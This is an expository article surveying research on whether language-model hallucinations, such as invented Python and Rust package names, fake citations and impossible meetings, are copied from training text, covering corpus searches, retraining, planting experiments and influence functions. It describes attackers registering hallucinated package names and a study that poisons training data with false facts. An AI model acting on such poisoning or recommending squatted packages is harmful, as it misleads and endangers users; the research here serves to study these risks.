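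Aerni and colleagues compared chatbot outputs with a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web, and Barmina and colleagues treat the resulting rates of copying as lower bounds. This treatment is reasonable if the models were trained on the matching pages, which is likely for widely copied text but uncertain for a page that exists only once.

A larger proxy would miss fewer sources. Xu and colleagues have indexed three recent snapshots of Common Crawl and estimate that indexing all of it, about a petabyte, would take one machine 1,200 days, or 1,500 machines less than a day. But the expected number of chance matches grows in proportion to the corpus, so a match on a short span would be even weaker evidence. A proxy is therefore most useful for strings as unusual as "vegetative electron microscopy".

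### A match is not a cause

Even with the complete corpus, a match does not prove that the document caused the output, as Pythia's list of liver-test abbreviations showed. Liu and colleagues give this warning about OLMoTrace and add that users should not treat the matched documents as evidence that an answer is true. In one of their examples, an OLMo model solved a math contest problem and wrote out the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. OLMoTrace found the same line of working in the training data. The model may have remembered the line, or it may have learned the formula from many other examples and done the calculation.

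The wording can also come from the user. About a fifth of the confidently generated six-token runs that Wuhrmann and colleagues examined repeated part of the prompt. A common phrase may match thousands of documents, and the ten that OLMoTrace retrieves may not include any that influenced the output.

Training data attribution methods connect outputs to training documents. Wuhrmann and colleagues divide them into similarity-based methods, which include all the searches above, and causal ones. Some similarity-based methods don't rely on shared words, such as the one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which ranks training documents by how closely the model's internal representation of each resembles that of the output. Like the searches above, this ranking is not a claim about influence. Causal methods measure the effect of removing a document, either by retraining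 the model or by estimating the result with influence functions, which Liu and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

Finding no match for an output also doesn't show that it has no source in the training text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages from a model's training data that the model could complete. They deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of them word for word, even though an exact search of its training data would have found none of the full passages. It was helped by near-duplicates, by shorter fragments of the same text, or by simple patterns such as counting.

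## What was found when false outputs were traced to training text

Ravichander and colleagues made the broadest attempt to trace false outputs to training text. Their benchmark, HALoGEN, has 10,923 prompts across nine tasks, including writing Python programs, summarizing news stories and finding scientific references. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models, split each response into single claims, and checked the claims automatically. They then took false claims from five kinds of prompt and looked for them in the models' training data, or in a proxy corpus where the training data were secret.

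They sorted the false claims into three types:

- In a Type A error, the training data contained the correct fact, but the model still got it wrong.
- In a Type B error, the training data contained the false claim, or a statement that was correct only in its original context.
- In a Type C error, the training data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

Only Type B errors could have been copied from the training text. Type C errors are inventions or recombinations. A Type A label means only that the right answer was available, so it doesn't show where the false answer came from. An error can be both Type A and Type B. If a corpus contains news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya, a model that answers "Kenya" has made an error of both types.

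### Made-up Python packages

For the programming task, Ravichander and colleagues used 1,085 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. OLMo's programs contained 1,767 imports. Of these, 149 (8 percent) named packages that appear in neither the Python Package Index nor the documentation of the standard library, the modules that come with Python. The 149 imports used 73 distinct names, and a search of Dolma found 28 of those names.

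The other seven models they traced had undisclosed training data. For the Llama models they searched C4, a cleaned portion of Common Crawl, and for the GPT models they searched OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

| Model | Text searched | False names found | Share (percent) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma, its own corpus | 28 of 73 | 38 | 28 to 50 |
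| Llama 2 7B | C4, a proxy | 23 of 53 | 43 | 31 to 57 |
| Llama 2 13B | C4, a proxy | 26 of 58 | 45 | 33 to 58 |
| Llama 2 70B | C4, a proxy | 31 of 61 | 51 | 39 to 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | C4, a proxy | 18 of 30 | 60 | 42 to 75 |
| Llama 3 70B | C4, a proxy | 21 of 29 | 72 | 54 to 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText, a proxy | 16 of 38 | 42 | 28 to 58 |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText, a proxy | 13 of 25 | 52 | 33 to 70 |

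The intervals in the last column account for the small number of names, and they are wide. The highest share, 72 percent, is based on 29 names and a proxy corpus. Only the OLMo row compares a model with its own training data.

To see where the names came from, Ravichander and colleagues read the matching documents for five names from each model. They found five explanations:

- The name is a local import from one programmer's project.
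- The package exists, but the index lists it under a different name.
- The package is deprecated, meaning that its developers no longer support it.
- The name belongs to a class or function, which is a component inside another package.
- The name comes from a program in another language.

In all five cases, the training text was correct in its original context. On this evidence, copied package names almost always come from correct text reused in the wrong place, so removing every error from the corpus would not prevent most of them.

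Some of the names counted as false are correct. `rest_framework`, which two of the Llama 2 models produced, is the import name for a popular web toolkit that the index lists as `djangorestframework`. Ravichander and colleagues give five examples of false names from GPT-4: `googlesearch`, `geometry_msgs`, `old_module`, `win32com` and `moveit_msgs`. All except `old_module` are names of real software. `win32com` is part of the `pywin32` package, and the two ending in `msgs` belong to a robotics system with its own distribution channels. A program that imports these real names would run if the right software were installed.

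Such miscounts can be large. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five newer models and at first counted the import names of real packages as hallucinations. Correcting this and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Overlooking the standard library causes a larger error. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the measured rate for Python under ordinary settings was 32.3 percent without a list of standard modules and 24.7 percent with one. HALoGEN's check included the standard library, so it avoids this second error.

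Misjudged names might also explain why the share found in C4 rises from 43 percent for the smallest Llama 2 model to 72 percent for the larger Llama 3 model. If stronger models invent fewer names, real names that the checker failed to recognize make up a larger share of those it marked as invented. The counts are too small to test this.

Other matches are placeholders, such as `my_class`, `your_module` and `yourapp`. A model could easily produce these without drawing on a particular document, for the same reasons as `your_project_directory`. Ravichander and colleagues do not report a comparison with plausible names that no model produced, or with the models' *correct* package names, which would presumably match more often. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that when a model picks its answer from a supplied text, an answer that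 is frequent in the training corpus is much more likely to be true. Good output therefore normally matches training text too, so a match for a false name is weak evidence that the model copied it.

For OLMo, then, 38 percent is closer to an upper limit on exact copying than to an estimate of it. At least 45 of the 73 names have no exact source in Dolma, so the model must have invented them or put them together from pieces.

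### Larger counts of false package names

Security researchers have counted false package names on a much larger scale, because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models keep recommending. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 programs with 16 models and extracted 2.23 million package names. Of these, 19.7 percent did not exist in the relevant public registry. The share of nonexistent names averaged 5.2 percent for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7 percent for open models.

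Spracklen and colleagues did not search any training text, but they tested two of the explanations that Ravichander and colleagues found. One was that models repeat the names of packages that have since disappeared. To test this, they listed 12,871 packages that had been available from the Python index between 2020 and 2022 and were no longer there. Only 133 of the 76,489 distinct false Python names (0.17 percent) were on the list, though the researchers had expected a sizable share.

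The other explanation was confusion between languages. Of the same 76,489 names, 6,705 (nearly 9 percent) were valid packages in npm, the JavaScript registry. Registries for eight other languages and platforms added only 663. Some of the JavaScript matches must be accidental, because npm then held 5.1 million packages, about nine times as many as the Python index, and a made-up name built from ordinary programming words had a fair chance of being taken there. Together, deleted packages and other languages explain less than a tenth of the false names.

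Most of the rest do not look like typos. Spracklen and colleagues counted the single-character changes between each false name and the nearest real one. Only 13.4 percent were one or two changes away, and 48.6 percent were at least six away.

They also compared the models and found that 81 percent of the distinct false names were each produced by only one model. This counts against the idea that most false names are copied from widely available text, since models trained on similar data should then make the same mistakes. Several of the models belonged to the same family and presumably shared training data. The finding doesn't rule out copying from rare documents, which one model might memorize and another might not.

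When 500 prompts that had produced a false name were each repeated ten times, 43 percent of the names came back every time and 39 percent never did. The names that always came back are evidently not random accidents, but a model can repeat a guess as consistently as something it memorized.

Two results fit learning theory's prediction that models make things up where the training text is sparse. All 16 models in the Python tests gave false names more often for questions and packages that had become popular only in the previous year. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used prompts from real chatbot conversations and found that 47 of the 403 Python modules that five models used did not exist. None of the names that appeared in hundreds of programs was false.

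In April 2026 Churilov reran the prompts of Spracklen and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they named did not exist. The five models had 104 false names in common, 54 of which were one character away from a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned these names from the same tutorials and forum posts, which often refer to a package by an informal name. The models may also have applied the same naming habits too widely, which would also produce shared names.

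At least 23 of the names the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries later removed. A model could have learned such a name from text written while the package was available. The attackers may also have chosen names that people and models tend to guess.

### False names in Rust

Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software, has fewer users than Python and presumably appears less in training data. Its packages are called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 programming tasks to six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and extracted 48,494 references to crates. They classified 10,779 of them (22.2 percent) as hallucinated.

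Nearly half of the hallucinated references (45 percent) were to real parts of existing software that the model had treated as separate crates. The most frequent, with 1,086 occurrences, was `thread`, a module of Rust's standard library that a program has to refer to as `std::thread` or declare in advance. HALoGEN found similar errors in Python, where models named classes and functions as packages. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models were applying Python's looser import rules to Rust. More than half of the misplaced Rust names came from at least two models, compared with a quarter of the other false names.

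The remaining names were mostly close to real ones. About 86 percent of their occurrences were within five character changes of an existing crate, and in a third of cases the model had left out a hyphen, writing `httpresponse` for `http-response`. Spracklen and colleagues found the opposite for Python, but they mostly collected names by asking the model which packages the code needed, while Zheng and colleagues read them from the code. A slightly wrong name could be an imperfect memory of the real one, but a search for exact matches would record it as having no source.

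Zheng and colleagues also looked for names from outside Rust. Among the false names that occurred more than ten times, excluding the misused modules, 38.9 percent clearly belonged to another language or platform. One example, `winuser`, comes from Microsoft's programming interface for Windows. This share is much higher than the 9 percent for Python and JavaScript. However, it covers only frequent names and depends on the researchers' own judgment of which names clearly belonged elsewhere.

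The models whose outputs Ravichander and colleagues traced date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones. Churilov tested newer models, as did Zheng and colleagues, but neither study searched a training corpus, so they show that false names persist but not how many are copied from training text. Anyone could repeat the OLMo search on OLMo 2, whose training data are also public.

### Meetings that never happened

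False package names are unusual because they are often real strings from somebody's code. Results were very different for HALoGEN's 1,500 questions about impossible meetings, such as one between Nietzsche and Watt. OLMo failed to reject the premise in 1,256 cases, Llama 2 13B in 410 and Llama 3 8B in 115.

Ravichander and colleagues took 100 of the false accounts from each of these models and counted a Type B error if they found both names in the same document. This test can overcount copying, since a list of famous people would pass it. Even so, the two names rarely occurred together in any of the corpora. They classed an error as Type A if the corpus gave both people's dates of birth and death, because the training data then contained enough information to work out that the meeting was impossible.

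Some details in the story may still have a source even though the meeting has none. Falcon, another of the 14 models, wrote that the comedian Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani became close friends in the early 1960s and co-wrote a play called *Fun City* in 1965. Stefani was an Italian missionary who died in 1930, before Rivers was born. But Rivers did co-write *Fun City*, which opened on Broadway in 1972, so the title probably came from training text even though the friendship is invented. In such a case, a search for the two names together finds nothing, although part of the answer has a source.

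### Senators and their colleges

Another set of 500 prompts asks whether a given state ever had a U.S. senator who attended a given college. The correct answer is always no. A model that answers yes has to name somebody, so it attributes the wrong state or college to a senator. For example, Mixtral named John Breckinridge when asked about Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania.

Ravichander and colleagues traced the wrong colleges that OLMo and five Llama models gave for senators. They counted an error as Type A if the corpus contained a Wikipedia article with the senator's actual college. For Type B, they required documents that mentioned the senator and the wrong college together, then read a sample of ten to see whether any supported the false claim. This test is much stricter than the one for meetings. For the Llama models, the correct college was usually in C4.

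Missing information is thus a poor explanation for these errors, at least if the Llama models trained on the same Wikipedia articles. The question's format may be part of the cause. Under the prompt's instructions, the model must answer yes or no before giving a name. Once it has written "yes", the most natural continuation is a senator's name, whether or not one fits. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that many models answered questions about pairs of scientists incorrectly even though they had learned the deciding fact.

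### Summaries and simplified texts

Ravichander and colleagues read 100 false statements that the better models made when summarizing articles. In 83 of them, the model had garbled something in the article, for example by attaching an action to the wrong person. Only 17 introduced a fact from outside the article, and OLMo produced 11 of those.

They then examined 50 more false statements by OLMo, of which 23 added outside information. Twenty of the 23 contained a fact specific enough to trace, and seven added a date or another detail about time. For each fact, they read ten relevant documents from the training data, and they found no support for any of the facts. Ten documents are a tiny part of Dolma, so they could have missed a source, but they probably would have found a widely repeated falsehood.

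The results look more favourable to copying for simplification, where the models had to rewrite difficult sentences in plainer language. Among 100 false statements, 49 contained an added term that could be checked, and 32 of these terms (65 percent) occurred in the pretraining data. The search covered only the terms, and since ordinary words occur in any large corpus, finding them does not show that the corpus contained the false statements. It is more remarkable that the other 17 terms did not occur at all.

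The share of false outputs that were copies varied with the type of claim. At most about four in ten false package names were copies, based on a search of OLMo's own corpus. Almost none of the imaginary meetings or facts added to summaries were. The difference probably reflects how specific the claims are. A package name is one short string, which can easily exist somewhere in a corpus of billions of documents, but few people have written about a meeting between two particular people who could not have met.

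### References and citation counts

Niimi tested references, using citation counts as a proxy for how often a paper appeared in the training text. He asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and looked up the citation counts on Google Scholar. He gave each reference 2 points if it was entirely correct, 1 if it pointed to a real paper but had errors, and 0 if no such paper existed. References with more than the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245 points, and the others averaged 0.725.

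For 81 references to real papers, he also used a program to score how similar the generated text was to the correct reference. The scores rose with the logarithm of the citation count, which explained 56 percent of their variation. He then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and fitted the curve

similarity = 1 / (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523 ln c))

where c is the number of citations. The curve reaches one half when ln c = 2.360/0.523 = 4.51, or at about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where the model begins to shift from composing references to recalling them.

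He puts a second threshold at 1,248 citations, beyond which he considers the references memorized almost word for word. This is the citation count of the least cited paper in a cluster of nearly perfect references, not a value taken from the curve, which has reached only about 0.80 at that point. Near-verbatim recall is common above roughly 1,000 citations, but the references to several papers well above the threshold were still wrong. The reference to a retrieval paper with 12,218 citations, for instance, had the right title but the wrong journal, volume and year.

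Some parts of a reference become reliable at lower citation counts than others. Niimi checked seven parts of each of the 68 partly wrong references. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate from fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong until about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. This makes sense if people often mention a paper by its title and first author but give the page numbers only in a bibliography.

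The year of publication had no relation to the citation count. Niimi thinks the model bases the year on when the topic was popular. But he prompted the model for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the example year. The four faulty references he uses to show typical errors are all dated 2023, while the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022. The model may have taken the year from the prompt, in which case this part of the result is weak evidence about memory.

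Frequent text can also interfere with other frequent text. The most cited paper that GPT-4.1 got wrong has 19,612 citations. It is by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues and describes generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images. The same group had published a very similar paper in 2014 under almost the same title, and several surveys cover the subject. GPT-4.1 gave the right authors and journal but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title, as if the paper were a survey. It apparently combined pieces from similar works, as the interference explanation predicts.

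The study supports the prediction that accuracy on arbitrary facts rises with their frequency. But it covers only one model and one field, and Niimi could not count how often any reference occurs in GPT-4.1's training data.

### When the checker is wrong

Researchers have to establish that a reference is false before they can trace its source. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), a re-audit, shows how badly this can go. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing work. He took this as evidence that models were fabricating references, but withdrew the claim in November.

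The original program read the citations from PDF files. If a space was missing after a DOI, the standard identifier for publications, the program treated the following text as part of the identifier. The lookup then failed, and the program recorded the identifier as made up. It also mistook fragments of tables and captions for references. For the re-audit, İlter took the bibliographies from the papers' source files. He looked up each reference in several databases and counted a failed lookup as unknown, not as proof that the work did not exist.

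The original audit had flagged 939 citations as phantoms. Of these, 208 matched nothing in the authors' bibliographies and were probably fragments. The other 731 were real references, and the new program confirmed that 652 of them were existing works. İlter checked the remaining 79 and found no fabricated references, so every flag had been a false alarm.

The original audit missed all the fabricated references in the papers. İlter found 13 among the 9,012 references that could be checked, or 0.14 percent (95 percent interval, 0.08 to 0.25 percent). Eleven of the 13 were in two papers. He made the final judgements himself with help from an AI assistant, and no second person checked them. The rate does not measure how often any model hallucinates, because nobody knows how many of the survey authors used a model.

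Nine of the 13 were recombinations, which İlter calls "chimeric" references. One refers to a real paper about Self-Refine, a method for getting models to improve their own answers, but has invented authors and an extra phrase in the title. It carries the paper's correct identifier, so a program that only checks whether the identifier exists would accept it. Other chimeras had titles so altered that a search no longer led to the original, and a checker would take them for pure inventions. An automatic comparison of author names caught only two of the nine. İlter identified the others by reading the entries and looking for the real works behind them.

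## Experiments that add or remove training documents

A corpus search can find a document that matches a model's output, but it cannot show whether the model would have produced that output without training on the document. Comparing text that models repeat with text they don't also fails to answer this, because phrases that are common in a corpus tend to be easy to guess. To settle the question, researchers have to change the training data. They train one model with the documents and another without them, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs.

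### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measurement by adapting Feldman's formula from labels to running text:

memorization of x = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly when given the tokens before them. Some made-up figures show how the score behaves:

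| Document | Accuracy if trained with it | Accuracy if trained without it | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of an unusual local event | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stock-market notice written from a template | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Badly garbled web page | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A model can learn the notice's template from other notices, so the notice scores low. The garbled page also scores low, because the models barely learn it.

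Random variation between training runs would hide the effect of a single document if only two models, one trained with it and one without, were compared. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. For any document, about 100 models were trained on it and about 300 were not. They did this for three datasets. In the news dataset, reports of specific events often had fairly high scores, while templated notices about stock options scored about 0.04.

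Among articles with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose, which limits its use for copied falsehoods. If a hundred web pages contain "vegetative electron microscopy", removing one would change little, so each page would get a low score even though together they taught the model the phrase. To test this, researchers have to remove all the pages at once.

The same formula can measure a training document's effect on a different text, such as a model's false answer. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 24,576 articles written by Grover, a news-generating model. The strongest effects were about half as large as those on real news articles held out from training. But Grover had trained on many more articles than the 2.1 million in the experiment, so the experiment was probably missing some of its sources. The researchers also did not separate true statements from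 false ones.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed substitutes that need less. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". Their method compares the probability of the continuation after its original prompt with its average probability after many unrelated prompts. If the two are similar, the phrase is simply common. In the largest models they examined, 55 to 90 percent of the passages that the usual completion test labelled as memorized failed this stricter test. They also retrained a small model to test 50 phrases, and the results had a correlation of 0.71 with those of their method. The agreement is good but imperfect, and the method removes nothing from the training data, so it can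 only suggest a cause.

### Memorized sentences in translation models

In an early experiment linking memorization to hallucination, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) trained ten German–English translation models on random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs (*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*). They scored each pair by how much closer the translation came to the reference when the pair was in the training data. They then took the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random others, and added a common word to the start of each, trying 30 different words. They counted a hallucination when a model had translated the original sentence acceptably but its translation of the altered sentence had almost nothing in common with the first.

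At least one of the added words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorized sentences but in only one of the random sentences. The gap was smaller when the measure of memorization gave credit only for translations that matched the reference exactly, with hallucinations in 8 memorized sentences and 4 random ones.

This suggests that a model can memorize a sentence's translation without learning how its parts translate, which leaves it little basis for translating a slightly changed version. But Raunak and colleagues chose the sentences by their memorization scores, and heavily memorized sentences may be unusual in other ways that make their translations easy to disrupt. The test also doesn't show that the hallucinated translations were copied from the training data.

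In a second experiment, which came closer to producing copied text, the researchers added 21,000 wrong translations to the training data. In one version, they paired each of 21 target sentences with 1,000 unrelated source sentences. They then gave the models a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future. A model trained without the wrong pairs translated it correctly, but the model trained on the repeated target sentences wrote that a football player "had never experienced a victory like this". This output is presumably one of the 21 target sentences or a blend of several, which would make it something like a copy of training text in the wrong place.

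### Deleting a text and retraining

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues found that a retrained model could still complete about 40 percent of the passages they had deleted from its training data. Their main model had 1.6 billion weights, and the test covered 151,598 passages. They checked a random sample of the passages the retrained model completed and found a near-duplicate of each one in the training data.

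The researchers also tried stricter filters based on *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The strictest removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage. The retrained model completed only about 1 percent of the passages, and many of those followed a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no passage that a model had recreated without either similar text in its training data or a pattern to follow.

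Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo 2, which completed an even higher share of the passages word for word (74.4 percent). They ran it alongside nine other experiments in a single training run, which greatly reduces the cost. They checked whether the experiments affected one another and found little sign of it.

Liu and colleagues then reversed the procedure. They chose three texts too recent for their models to have seen, including a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one set, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, at different positions each time, so that the versions together contained the whole text though none was readable on its own. Even a model with 0.5 billion weights could complete the original word for word after brief training on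 these versions. Randomly changing the case of letters also worked well, because it changes how the software splits the text into tokens. Cutting the text into short pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed.

A false output with no match in the corpus, like most of OLMo's false package names, is therefore not necessarily invented. For long passages, a search for shared runs of five tokens should find most sources, since deleting text that contained such runs stopped nearly all of the completions. But many package names are shorter than five tokens, so this search can't find their sources.

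### Planting new text

Adding text is often easier than removing it, because researchers can write something the model has certainly never seen. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took partly trained versions of Pythia and continued training two copies of each. The control copy received the original data, and the treatment copy received the same data with a few passages replaced by text from web pages published after Pythia's corpus was complete.

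After seeing a passage once, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it on average, and about 5 if the tokens were in random order. The models remembered even less when each training step covered more text, and Pythia's original training used steps eight times larger than those behind the 12-token figure. Huang and colleagues conclude that models of this size almost never memorize a long passage from a single exposure. Of the passages they examined that Pythia seemed to have memorized after one or a few appearances, 54 percent followed a template whose details were mostly in the prompt. Most of the others were variants of more common text or simple patterns.

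The result is less reassuring for fabrications, because a name and a date fit easily into 12 tokens. Feldman's argument that a good learner should memorize some things it sees only once could therefore still hold for short facts. But 12 tokens was the peak, and the models forgot some of them as training continued.

Models can also produce memorized text in response to the wrong prompt. The Stanford AI Lab post describes models that continued the opening of the first Harry Potter novel with "perfectly normal, thank you very much". They gave the same continuation when the prompt instead named Mr and Mrs Weasley, or a Mr and Mrs Slytherin at number twenty-one. A model that did the same with biographies would produce a misplaced copy, attaching one person's details to another.

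*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted texts in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, from the start of training. It randomly assigned book passages, invented biographies and other texts to appear between 0 and 256 times, so simpler texts could not be systematically repeated more often. The models memorized a text better when it made up a larger share of the corpus. With the same number of copies, they memorized it less well after training on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. They could also forget texts that appeared only early in training. Counting a text's matches in the training data is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has memorized it, because the size of the corpus and the timing of the copies also matter.

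### Planting false statements

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight models, with between 0.5 billion and 48 billion weights, on texts containing deliberately false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the planted capital to the real one in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests. Because control models received the same texts with the correct capitals, these errors can be attributed to the planted statements.

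They then tested whether the falsehood affected decisions. In a guessing game, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed program then chose whichever of eight city cards best fitted the answers. It chose the planted capital more often than it did with the control models, but only by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The models had apparently learned how to continue a sentence about a capital, but did not always apply the false fact when a question took another form.

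Training on false documents also caused wrong answers that appeared in none of the planted sentences. The share of correct choices in the game fell in all eight models. In Gemma 2, it fell from 88.1 to 61.7 percent, while choices of the planted capital rose by only 10.3 points, so many of the new errors were other cities. When some answers are based on the true capital and others on the false one, together they can point to a third city. A corpus search for that third city would find no source for the error, even though the false documents had caused it.

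Tian and Rizoiu found something similar with real misinformation. Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires stated that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the posts, on corrected versions, or on unrelated text, then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. The models trained on the posts mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 answers after training on the corrected versions and 1 after training on unrelated text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183. Others repeated the posts' claim but changed the number to 133, 18 or 13.

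To find out which part of the posts caused the false story, they wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately. The wording caused it, whether or not the number was correct. When the passages said "arrests for arson", models repeated the claim in 7 of 12 answers with the correct figure of 24 and in 8 of 12 with the false figure of 183. When the passages used the accurate wording about charges, no answers repeated the claim.

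False documents can still affect a model after further training has corrected its answers. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements about capitals in place of true ones, then retrained them on the true capitals. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons, but chose the right card in only 10.8 percent of games, slightly worse than guessing. Control models that received the same retraining scored 88.4 percent. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web.

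### Estimating influence without retraining

Nobody can retrain a large commercial model for every suspicious output. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate what would happen if one document were added or removed. The basic formula is

influence of z on an output = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and L(z, θ) is its loss on the training document z, which is lower when the model predicts the document better. The gradient ∇L describes how each weight affects the loss, so −∇L is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights. f is the logarithm of the output's probability, and ∇f describes how each weight affects it. H describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus rises when the weights move, and multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the push most in the directions where that loss rises most sharply. If the resulting push makes the output more likely,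 the document has positive influence.

For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have 52 billion rows and as many columns. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately. They still had to compute a gradient for each training passage, so they searched only part of the corpus, usually about 10 million passages. EK-FAC was about as accurate as an older, much slower method. However, they measured accuracy against a small adjustment of the finished model, and earlier work had found that influence functions often predict the results of retraining poorly.

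A score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the document would raise the output's probability by about 10 percent. Higher scores were rare. For famous quotations, the most influential passages contained the quotation itself, which shows that the method can detect obvious copying. But the top passage for the first line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, presumably because the corpus already contains so many copies that one more would barely change the probability. For ordinary chatbot answers, Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of a copied sentence or paragraph, and many passages each contributed a little. But those answers came from a larger model with further training, so the scores describe how smaller base models would have learned such text.

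Word order had a surprisingly strong effect. For a made-up statement that the first president of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, a training sentence had much less influence if it gave the name before the office. This is a reason to be cautious about searches that only check whether two names appear in the same document, like HALoGEN's test for impossible meetings. A document can contain both names and still do little to make the model connect them in the order they appear in its output.

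*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) extended gradient-based tracing to all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion weights. Its method, TrackStar, reduces each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, after corrections similar to H⁻¹, and ranks passages by how closely their gradients point in the same direction as the output's. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

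Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, the search formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, on 5,415 facts such as the country where Carleton College is located. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. Its top ten results included at least one such passage for 84.5 percent of the facts, compared with 51.5 percent for TrackStar. But one extra training step on a passage retrieved by TrackStar raised the model's probability of giving the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a passage retrieved by BM25.

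The passages that most affect a model's answer often don't state the fact in question. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", but the most influential passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the Ethiopian name. The same kind of guess about another person could easily be false, even if no training document contained the error.

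*DataDignity* (2026) tests tracing methods on models trained on an invented encyclopedia, so the true source of an answer is known. It includes decoy documents on the same subject with the crucial facts removed. In most settings, a method that combined text search with the model's internal activity beat the best text search alone.

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers that their model got wrong. For 28.5 percent of these, TrackStar retrieved at least one passage that supported the wrong answer. Many of those answers turned out to be acceptable, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the answer key had "comedian", so copied falsehoods with a retrieved source must make up less than 28.5 percent. But TrackStar often misses supporting passages even for true facts, and it may have missed the sources of some false answers. Most of the retrieved passages matched only part of the claim,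 which suggests that the wrong answers were usually guesses based on loose associations. For example, when asked for the language of *Présent*, the model answered English instead of French, and one of the most influential passages was a web page that repeatedly stated that an entry was available in English.

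## How much training text models reproduce, with and without being prompted for it

Planting a text in the training data shows whether a model can learn it, but not how often users will see it, which depends heavily on the prompt. A model's *capability* is how much training text it outputs when someone tries to extract it, while its *propensity* is how much it outputs when nobody is trying. Most research has measured capability, which is useful for judging the worst case in privacy and copyright. Propensity matters more for made-up answers, since people who get a false reference or telephone number have usually asked an ordinary question.

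### Measuring what a model can reproduce

The standard test of whether a model can reproduce training text is *prefix continuation*, on which most definitions of memorization build. The tester usually gives the model 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether it continues with the next 50, or about 37 words. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes this length as the accepted minimum for claiming extraction. The test is demanding, since a model that gives every correct token a probability of 90 percent will produce all 50 in a row only about 0.5 percent of the time.

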